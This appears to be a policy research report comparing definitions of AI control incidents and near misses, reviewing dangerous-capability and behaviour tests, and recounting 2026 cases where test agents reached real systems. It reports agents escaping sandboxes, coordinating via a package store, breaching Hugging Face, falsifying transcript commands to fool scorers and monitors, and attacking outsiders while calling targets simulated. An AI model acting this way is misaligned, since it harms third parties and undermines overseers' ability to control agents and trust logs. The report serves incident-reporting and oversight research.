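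The US guidance of 16 October 2026 is the only one of these texts written specifically for agents that exceed their limits. The National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued it as a set of voluntary practices. It defines a control incident as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures", as quoted by the National Law Review. The operator must have imposed those measures to define the task or to ensure human oversight. A control near-miss falls short of an incident but carries a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

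The official term is "SI control incident". An executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies mostly have in mind developers and testers of highly capable agents, particularly agents that are not yet public and run with reduced safeguards.

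The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST in March 2026 that federal definitions of a cybersecurity incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem. An agent that breaks into another company's server can cause both at once.

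### Harm and broken limits

Because a control incident is a broken limit, it can be harmless. For the US agencies, a near-miss is an event that nearly broke a limit, whereas in hazard analysis it is an event that nearly caused a loss. An event can nearly break a limit without coming close to causing a loss. Suppose a sandbox stops 99 of every 100 forbidden connections, and one in 1,000 of the connections that get through leads to serious harm. A connection that the sandbox stops may be a near-miss for the US agencies, but each forbidden attempt has only a one in 100,000 chance of leading to serious harm.

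Broken limits are easier to identify than potential harm. An investigator can often see in a log that an agent contacted a forbidden address, without having to guess what it might have done next. But operators choose their own limits. If one company forbids its agents all internet access and another allows it, the same visit to an outside website is a potential incident at the first company and ordinary work at the second. The stricter company could easily have more incidents even if its agents pose less danger. The word "implicit" in the US definition partly fixes this, since an operator can still say that something it never thought to forbid was obviously out of bounds, but it also gives the operator more discretion over what to count.

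### Who instructed the agent

In the US guidance, "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. Actions caused by prompt injection therefore count as instructed and are not control incidents. An example is an agent that sends out a customer database because an attacker hid the text "send the customer database to this address" in a web page it read. The same applies to actions that result from a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately trained into the model. The other definitions do not exclude such actions.

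The reason for the exclusion is that different causes may need different investigations even when the visible result looks the same, as Eurasia Review points out. After a prompt injection, investigators look for the attacker and the page that carried the text, whereas after an uninstructed break-in they look at the model's training and the task it was given. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is also considering splitting an update of its main incident-response guide into a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Prompt injection could go under Part A.

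TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion a blind spot. He has a commercial interest in the argument, since Mitiga sells security services to the companies he thinks the agencies have neglected. But who gave the order matters little to an organisation that has lost its database.

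This exclusion discards evidence that is useful for estimating catastrophe risk. An agent's escape can show both what the agent does without instructions and whether the barriers hold. If a prompt injection caused the escape, it shows little about the agent's uninstructed behavior, but an uninstructed agent could use the same hole in the sandbox. Catastrophes can also begin with a person deliberately using AI to do harm, which a count of control incidents would miss. Recording instructed and uninstructed events under separate labels would keep this evidence without exaggerating how often agents exceed their limits of their own accord.

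Marking them may be hard. An expert at BeyondTrust, an identity-security company, argued in a sponsored article that an agent's intent is usually unknown during an incident, and that investigators have the agent's identity, its permissions and a log of its actions. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises the argument in Arabic. Not knowing the intent is less of a problem when counting incidents later than when responding to an emergency, provided the logs still include everything the agent read.

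It is harder to classify an action when the agent follows an order based on a mistake. TechRadar describes incidents at Anthropic in which models treated tests as offline simulations because their operators had told them so, although the test machines were connected to the live internet. If an operator tells an agent to break into a simulated company and it breaks into a real one, the action is probably uninstructed, because the agencies' examples of control incidents include an agent exploiting a weakness that human error introduced. A company that preferred not to report the incident could still argue that the operator had ordered a break-in.

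### How likely the harm had to be

None of the AI definitions has a numerical threshold like the NRC's one in a million. The OECD definition requires harm to be plausible. Hazard analysis requires only that the event "could" have caused a loss, which taken literally includes almost any event. The US phrase, "reasonably foreseeable or imminent", joins two very different thresholds, and an event needs to meet only the looser one, "reasonably foreseeable".

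The answer also depends on whether people judge one event or the whole group it belongs to. If the sandbox stops 99 of 100 forbidden connections, a single blocked attempt had a 1 percent chance of getting through, and many people would not call that a foreseeable escape. But an agent that makes 1,000 such attempts will get through about ten times on average, and the chance that none succeeds is about one in 23,000, so an escape is practically certain. A company could therefore honestly record 1,000 near misses or none, depending on whether it judges the attempts together or one at a time.

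California's threshold requires the deception to demonstrate, but not necessarily cause, "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The baseline for that increase is unclear. If it is the developer's own estimate of the risk, another example of deception may not raise the estimate of a developer that already believes its model is deceptive, so a developer that had underestimated the problem would have more to report.

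### Four cases

Four simple cases show how far the definitions diverge.

1. In a closed test, evaluators ask a model to write code that breaks into a well-defended network, and it succeeds.
2. An agent working on a programming task tries to connect to a forbidden address. The sandbox blocks it and the agent carries on.
3. An agent gets out of its sandbox and logs in to another company's server. Investigators find no harm.
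4. Reviewers reading old logs discover that five weeks ago an agent falsified a record of its own actions to hide a safety check it had skipped. Nothing came of it.

No attacker is involved in any of them. The table assumes that New York's critical safety incident has the same four kinds as California's.

| Definition | 1. Passes capability test | 2. Sandbox blocks action | 3. Reaches outside system | 4. Found in logs later |
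|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Hazard, if misuse is plausible | Hazard at most | Hazard, or incident if the break-in is itself a harm | Hazard at most |
| AI Incident Database | Issue | Issue at most, unless harm was near | Incident, if harm was near | Issue, or incident if harm was near |
| Hazard analysis | No | Near miss, if a loss could have followed | Near miss | Near miss, if a loss could have followed |
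| EU AI Act | No | No | No, unless it infringed rights protections | No |
| California and New York | No | No | No, unless the agent deceived its developer | Yes, if it demonstrates materially higher catastrophic risk |
| US guidance | No | Control near-miss, if an escape was foreseeable | Control incident | Control incident, if significant |

The only event in the capability test was the test itself. It went as planned, and the model did what the evaluators asked without breaking any limit. Only the two definitions that also cover dangerous circumstances or future harm therefore include the test.

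The definitions differ most over an agent that reaches an outside system. In such cases, finding no harm may not mean that none occurred, because an intruder who copies data may leave few traces. The AI Incident Database allows for harm that has yet to "be detected". In the EU, the same behaviour could be classified differently depending on what the server held. Opening patients' records might infringe rules that protect the fundamental right to data protection, while opening weather data probably would not.

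If an attacker's prompt had caused the break-in, only the US result would change, from a control incident to nothing.

In the fourth case, the delay does not affect whether the event qualifies, but it shows that a monitor failed for five weeks to catch something it should have caught. At a nuclear plant this would be a degraded condition, and analysts would score all five weeks. The OECD's definition of a hazard can include the faulty monitor, because a circumstance can count as a hazard. Most of the other definitions apply to things that an AI system did, so a company could fix the agent and file its report without ever recording the monitor's failure.

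The definitions also don't settle what counts as one event. In British tests last July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review. That could be counted as one incident, ten or nineteen. A TechRadar article reports that four leading AI companies disclosed roughly 30 accounts between July and October, but by its author's own tally there were most likely over 80 cases. The article does not explain what he counted as a case.

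### Narrow or wide

The first argument for a narrow definition is that a broad one could produce too many reports. In research by BeyondTrust, coding agents issued about 1.28 million commands in four weeks, according to Lebanon24. If sandboxes had blocked one command in a thousand, there would have been 1,280 blocked actions, or about 46 a day. Most would probably have been trivial, such as an agent trying to download a software package from a site that nobody had added to the approved list. By comparison, US nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in all of 2024. Someone reading thousands of reports of blocked downloads may well miss a serious one.

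Eurasia Review anticipates the objection that protected logs and careful reports take expertise and equipment, and that a standard only the largest laboratories can meet would leave smaller teams less able to find and share dangerous failures. It suggests common templates and shared testing facilities to spread the burden. Vague criteria are also a problem when the law requires reporting. California can impose civil penalties for violations of its act, and "could plausibly have led to harm" is a poor basis for a fine because two competent engineers may disagree about whether an event meets that description. Death and bodily injury are much easier to establish.

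Advocates of a wide definition reply that the informative events usually hurt nobody. The misread valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 and the 14 gauge faults at Buncefield did no serious harm. If petrol depots had reported only events that caused death or injury, Buncefield would have had nothing to report before the explosion. Events that cause minor harm are a poor substitute for these harmless ones, because the drilling record suggests that common injuries can have different causes from deaths. A chatbot's bad medical advice may similarly be weak evidence of whether an agent could escape its developer's control.

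The argument that there would be too many reports is strong for blocked actions but weak for other near misses, because agents rarely get through. Lebanon24 reports that one laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, few enough for a company to write up. Six is also too few to estimate the rate precisely, since by chance alone it is consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from about 2 to 13. Leaving out the harmless incidents would shrink the record further and save the company almost no work. The number of reports therefore gives California no reason to exclude cases where an agent breaks into an outside system without hurting anyone, or where a thief copies a model's weights.

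Blocked actions need different treatment, and an AI company could borrow the NRC's idea of screening in stages. It could log every blocked action automatically, report only the totals together with the number of attempts, and write a description when an agent tries something new. It would then have both the rate and the unusual cases without anyone having to read 46 reports a day. Even if each block is trivial, a sudden rise in the total could mean that a new model attempts prohibited actions more often.

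The definition can also vary with the purpose. A presentation at a NIST workshop in May distinguished information sharing, which is an ongoing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, from incident reporting, which is a formal notification to a designated authority about a qualifying event (NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026)). A wide definition suits information sharing, and a narrower one suits incident reporting. The US agencies roughly follow this division, since they ask companies to share near-misses voluntarily after meeting their legal duties.

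A legal definition can be narrow without requiring harm. New York attempted this in its 2025 text, which limited the duty to a few kinds of event and required evidence of increased risk. It would have covered a theft of weights that hurt nobody, if the theft gave such evidence. Someone would still have had to judge whether the risk had increased, but California's clause on deception also requires that judgment. California could revisit its definition of a critical safety incident, but the yearly review that SB 53 requires of the state's Department of Technology covers only the definitions of a frontier model and its developers.

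Whichever definition a company or regulator adopts, someone has to judge how bad a harmless event could have been. An easy first step towards the kind of review the NRC gives its scores would be to have several raters score the same twenty events and check how often they agree. If one rater calls a blocked connection trivial and another calls it a near miss, the count may rise only because the second rater replaced the first.

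## Dangerous-capability and behaviour tests as precursors

AI developers learn much of what they know about a model's dangers from tests. In a capability test, evaluators tell a model to do something dangerous and record whether it can. In a behaviour test, they give it a task in a setting where it could also do something forbidden, and record whether it does. Most definitions of an AI near miss exclude a model's success in a capability test, but that success could still be a precursor.

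### Whether a test result is an event

The argument for counting such results as precursors is that inability is a barrier to harm. A model that cannot break into a well-defended network will not do so for a criminal or of its own accord, even if every other safeguard fails. In November 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a template for "inability" arguments that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. Once a model passes a test for the dangerous capability, the inability argument fails and one barrier is gone, although nothing has gone wrong yet, which fits the definition of a degraded condition.

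A result from a dangerous-capability or behaviour test can count as a precursor even though evaluators staged the test and no accident occurred. A diesel generator's monthly test is also staged, and a failure in it can count as a precursor.

A stronger objection is that a failed generator can be repaired, whereas a new capability usually persists. The NRC compares the degraded plant with the normal state to which it will return. There is no such state for a model that has learned to attack networks, because the model and its successors usually keep the skill. On this view, a new capability is a larger hazard, like a bigger tank of petrol, and belongs in the baseline. Counting crossed thresholds would also reward companies that test less, because they would find fewer.

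Both views can be right about different periods. Once a model gains a dangerous ability, its developer needs other barriers, such as limits on who may use the model and classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous activity). Until those barriers work, the system is in a degraded condition. After that, the ability is part of the ordinary risk of operating the model.

The condition may last indefinitely if a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer cannot force people who run the model themselves to keep the classifiers on. In 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. This gap may not persist, and AISI warns that it does not indicate whether open models will match the most recent jumps by closed models.

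### What capability tests have found

AISI's best-known cyber test is a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

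The step from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much by chance in more than a third of such comparisons. But the newer version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had solved that range before. An ability can therefore grow between two versions with the same name, so a company that tests only at release could date the loss of the barrier too late.

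Both ranges lacked active defenders, so AISI built a harder one called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. It took five months to build, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two had solved it by the start of December. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, at 95 percent confidence, a success rate of at least about 78 percent under those conditions.

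The conditions favoured the models in some ways. A set-up error gave them access to internal systems that they should have had to gain themselves. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also reports that nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, and that one of Windows' main protections was off for technical reasons. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or evade a capable security team. He also said that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

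Capability tests can underestimate or overestimate what a model can do. AISI capped the computing budget in its ranges and expects models to do better with more, so a failure there does not show that a model lacks the ability. A model can also appear to have a skill when it has only exploited a flaw in the test, and every model that AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat. Reviewers can catch this by reading the record of what the model did, though models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked.

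Companies turn results like these into decisions by setting thresholds. At "Critical", its highest level for cyber capability, OpenAI requires safeguards that robustly prevent attackers from using the model to exploit previously unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, from evaluations over the previous few days.

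In September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first time it had given a model this designation. In its tests, the model had broken out of a web browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system. The degraded condition, if there was one, started when Astra first had the ability, not on 7 August or in September. To date the start, an analyst using the NRC's approach would look back to the last test that Astra had failed. The condition ended when the new safeguards worked. Outsiders cannot easily establish either date.

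A model with a critical designation can still fail many hacking tests. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, which failed most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges and all of its elite ones, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra still found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in widely used software that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns significant help with known types of weapon for people with basic technical training, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. A list of crossed thresholds would omit that finding. Anthropic both set the CB-2 threshold and judged whether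 the model had crossed it.

The NRC's thresholds are arbitrary too, but it publishes a score for each precursor, so readers can see whether an event barely qualified. An AI developer could similarly publish success rates and the number of attempts, along with its judgement of whether the model crossed the threshold. Readers could then see the trend before a model crossed it. In February 2026, for instance, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend.

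### What behaviour tests have found

Capability tests show what a model can do when told to. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI used simulated hacking exercises to find out what it would do without being told (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). The agent had to break into a specified target on a specified network. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. AISI tested whether the agent would attack outsiders, such as volunteers who maintain public software, to compromise software the target relied on. This is called a supply-chain attack.

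Another AI model simulated the computers, the internet and the volunteers, so nobody could be harmed. The researchers ran 100 scenarios five times each, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Some runs ended because the agent used up its allotted steps, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

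A follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), compared eight models on the same evaluation. It also classified the main reason each model gave in its written reasoning when it stopped short of an attack.

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
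| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected an obstacle, such as failing to open an account. It may have been harmless partly because it was not good enough at attacking. This is the best evidence that inability works as a barrier, and that models of the path to disaster should include capability tests. The researchers think this barrier could also partly explain why attack rates rose as OpenAI's models became more capable. However, they relied on the models' own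 reasoning, which may not show why a model stopped.

Other behaviour tests have given lower rates. When AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage attempts, Mythos Preview actively did so 7 percent of the time, Opus 4.6 3 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 never.

In a behaviour test, the agent's action actually happens. It resembles a near miss, except that the outsiders it would have affected are fictional, so no harm could have followed. It is closer to a pilot in a simulator making a mistake that would be fatal in flight. An airline would want to know how often pilots make that mistake, although it would not record a crash.

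### What tests offer that field events do not

Testers know how many chances a model had to behave dangerously. Outsiders often lack that number when a company reports that an agent has broken into a server. AISI ran each of 100 scenarios five times. If the 500 runs were independent, the margin of error on 29.2 percent would be about 4 points either way. Runs of the same scenario probably tend to end alike, and if all five always did, the margin would be about 9 points. Even then, it would be hard to attribute the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to luck. A score of zero is less conclusive, because a model with a true rate of around 1 percent could still make no attacks in a few hundred runs.

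Evaluators can also change one thing and run the test again. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing and added one sentence telling it that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, so the instruction evidently prevented most of them but was not enough to stop them all. Field reports could not measure the effect of one simple barrier so cleanly.

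AISI also did this with a real incident. In July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer during an AISI test after describing the maintainer as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues took the model's working summary from just before a key step, added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, although it said when asked that the attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

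People normally have to imagine how a near miss could have gone worse, but in a replay a tester can create the worse conditions and count what happens. The NRC can only calculate how a damaged plant would have fared, because it cannot rerun a reactor accident 25 times.

Tests cannot measure how often the tested situation arises in real use. AISI's researchers asked for scenarios likely to elicit the behaviour, so 29.2 percent is the probability of an attack given a difficult task, repeated failure and an open internet connection. If one real task in 1,000 put Astra in that situation, it would attack in about 3 tasks in 10,000, assuming it behaved as it did in the test and nothing stopped it. If one task in ten did, it would attack in about 3 in 100.

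The choice of test situation can reverse the ranking of two models. In realistic browsing and workplace settings, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions. In AISI's hacking exercises, Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to attack outsiders. An agent can be careful with a customer's files and reckless in a competition, so neither result measures the model's general rate of misbehaviour.

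### Models that recognise tests

A model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour, which AISI calls evaluation awareness. This can bias results in either direction, because a model may attack more readily than it would in real life if it believes its targets are fake, or hold back if it believes somebody is checking its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues call the first belief simulation awareness to distinguish it from the second.

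Astra shows the first problem. In 89 percent of runs, it stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it sometimes gave this as a reason to go ahead with the attack. Its attack rate might therefore be lower against real targets. But it also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real, and it did not always have good evidence for its suspicions. In one case it claimed that a 64-character string had only 63 characters and was probably synthetic. Souly and colleagues suspect that some of these remarks were excuses for the attack rather than causes of it. They add that the attacks broke the instructions whether or not the targets were real.

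Anthropic's newer models show the second problem. The rate of attempted attacks fell from 60 percent for Mythos 5 to 1 percent or less for later models. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, and the later models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of the fall comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests. A developer that treated the fall as proof of safety could underestimate the rate of attempted attacks outside tests by a factor of 60 or more.

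More realistic tests would help. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reported a simulation that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. The later hacking simulation was also made more realistic, but Astra still doubted that it was real in most runs. Evaluators may have to improve the realism of their tests again for each generation of models.

Until then, bad behaviour in a test is better evidence than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating unwanted actions as important evidence even when a model says that it is in a simulation, partly because some models also say this during real use. In July, Mythos 5 mistakenly concluded that it was in a simulation and attacked somebody. Good behaviour after a model recognises a test is weak evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

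### Missing safeguards and real-world use

Evaluators often switch safeguards off to measure the underlying model, as OpenAI says AISI did in its cyber tests. The 29.2 percent is therefore a result for Astra without its classifiers, one of its main barriers. AISI thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. In an event tree, the attack and the classifiers' failure to block it would be separate branches, and the test gives a probability only for the attack.

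Multiplying the probability that a model attacks by the probability that a monitor fails to flag it would be valid only if the two were independent. Anthropic concluded that one of its own monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look legitimate. The reasoning that led the model to attack would also have helped it get past the monitor. Testing the model and the monitor separately could miss this connection.

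Ability shown in a test may not carry over to the real world. For biological weapons, a model that does well on written questions may not be able to help an untrained person do the physical work. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices. Of those with AI help, 5.2 percent completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it.

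This is evidence against claims that mid-2025 models could greatly help beginners, but only weak evidence against claims of moderate help, because the percentages correspond to about 4 successes among 77 people and 5 among 76. With so few successes, the trial cannot rule out that AI help nearly tripled the chance of success or cut it by three-quarters. It also tested only novices, the group CB-1 is about, whereas Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 concerned well-resourced actors. A trained team might get more from a model because it can already do the manual work and can tell when the advice is wrong.

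The trial dates from mid-2025, which is also old for this field. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of them. If models' usefulness in a laboratory has grown at a similar speed, the trial's results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

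## Test agents that reached real systems

GPT-6 Astra attacked fictional outsiders in AISI's hacking simulations, but in several other tests in 2026, agents got onto the internet and attacked real companies and people. Because nobody staged those attacks, the accounts of them are the closest thing in AI to the event reports that nuclear plants file. Each was an incident because the agents broke a limit their operators had set, and several also included a near miss for something worse.

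### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. OpenAI ran both without its cyber classifiers. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and many of those are probably impossible.

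OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. But the agents all fetched software from the same internal package store, and some, usually those with impossible tasks, noticed traces of the others there and began leaving messages. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Agents also exploited a previously unknown flaw in the store to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had accidentally exposed. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face that followed.

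The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, calculated from these figures that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

METR concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about a scorer they expected to check their work, whereas OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online. The agents had already worked out how to compute the flag for any task, but they assumed that the scorer would read each transcript and reject a flag found by the wrong route. OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

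The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the version of the report on the LessWrong forum, includes a passage in which one agent declines to take part and calls another's actions malicious.

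The sandbox had been failing for two months:

- On 8 May an agent in training, stuck on a task that needed the internet, tried to break out through the store. It failed, but left a file there by accident.
- On 12 and 13 May other agents began leaving each other notes in the store.
- By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around then, a team at OpenAI saw both the notes and the forbidden internet access.
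- On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the store.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop.
- On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. Staff found the administrator-level break-in the next day, took the store offline and tightened its rules. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

One day later the agents had a new message board. An analyst using the NRC's approach would date the start of the degraded condition to 26 May at the latest, six weeks before the attack. The monitor worked at least twice, but the people who received its alarms did not act strongly enough. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the message board meant, and that with hindsight some signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks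 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

The barrier that held was at Hugging Face, which noticed the intrusion and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Luck may have helped, because a large share of the agents had stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR does not know.

By then agents had run their own code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to one of its computing clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also used a customer's account at another company for storage and broken into a customer's rented computing environment at a third company. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

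Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not know either, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. It linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, when staff following up a separate alarm found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

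The same episode contained a near miss inside OpenAI. From 9 July, agents replaced a trusted software image in the store with one they controlled. Any test that fetched the image would have run it automatically, but OpenAI found no evidence that one did. No safeguard blocked this step. The agents made the swap to get an easier target to attack, so the likely damage was small, but the same method could do far more damage if applied to software that OpenAI uses elsewhere.

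In another near miss, the agents developed a way to make one command appear in their transcripts while a different one ran. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, in which an agent had used it, all in small tests meant to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see, while METR says that the agents altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. The two may mean different logs, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publishing its own. Monitoring is a weaker barrier if agents can falsify the records that monitors read.

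METR's outside investigation had limits. It dealt almost entirely with 7 to 13 July, so it did not examine the warnings in May or OpenAI's response to the attack. To review about 1,300 very long transcripts, the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and they could not rule out that these agents misled them. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. A reader on LessWrong wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash.

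### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for agents that had reached the internet. It reported three cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and added a fourth in September.

In every case the model had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a flag. The prompt did not say which systems were in scope. It said the model had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the exercises.

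| Model | How it treated the real target | Harm found |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Tried to abort the task, but the command did not work | Unauthorised access to outside systems |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Recognised a real company, assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on | Took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Mythos 5 | Called the internet a simulation | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's live database |
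| Internal research model | Called the internet a replica, then recognised a real company and stopped | Broke into a company's systems, downloaded files and left a remote-control program |

Nobody checked the internet connection before the tests or watched the logs during them. Anthropic had also switched off the classifiers it uses with its released models. The company thinks a prompt listing the systems in scope might have prevented the attacks.

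PyPI, the public library to which Mythos 5 had uploaded its software, removed the package after about an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran it belonged to security vendors who install new packages to inspect them. This was a near miss because an ordinary programmer could have installed the package during that hour. The package's obscurity may have protected people as much as PyPI's security did.

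The other barrier, the research model's decision to stop, was weak. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model recognised a real company, letting it take up to ten more actions each time. It backed off in only 5.5 percent of replays. If every further ten actions gave it the same independent chance of stopping, it would still be attacking after 100 actions in 57 percent of cases. If each run either stops within the first ten actions or never stops, the figure would be 94.5 percent. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth. Under the NRC's rule for equipment that worked, an analyst would score this barrier as more likely to fail than to hold.

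Reminders also lost much of their effect within three turns. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run with a reminder to leave alone any system that the task did not name. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came last, but 40 percent of the time when it came three turns earlier.

Two of the three organisations in the first report had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third at the end of July. The earliest of the three cases dated from April. The Opus 4.6 case happened in January but was discovered only in August, because Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from other kinds of work, and found no other case as severe.

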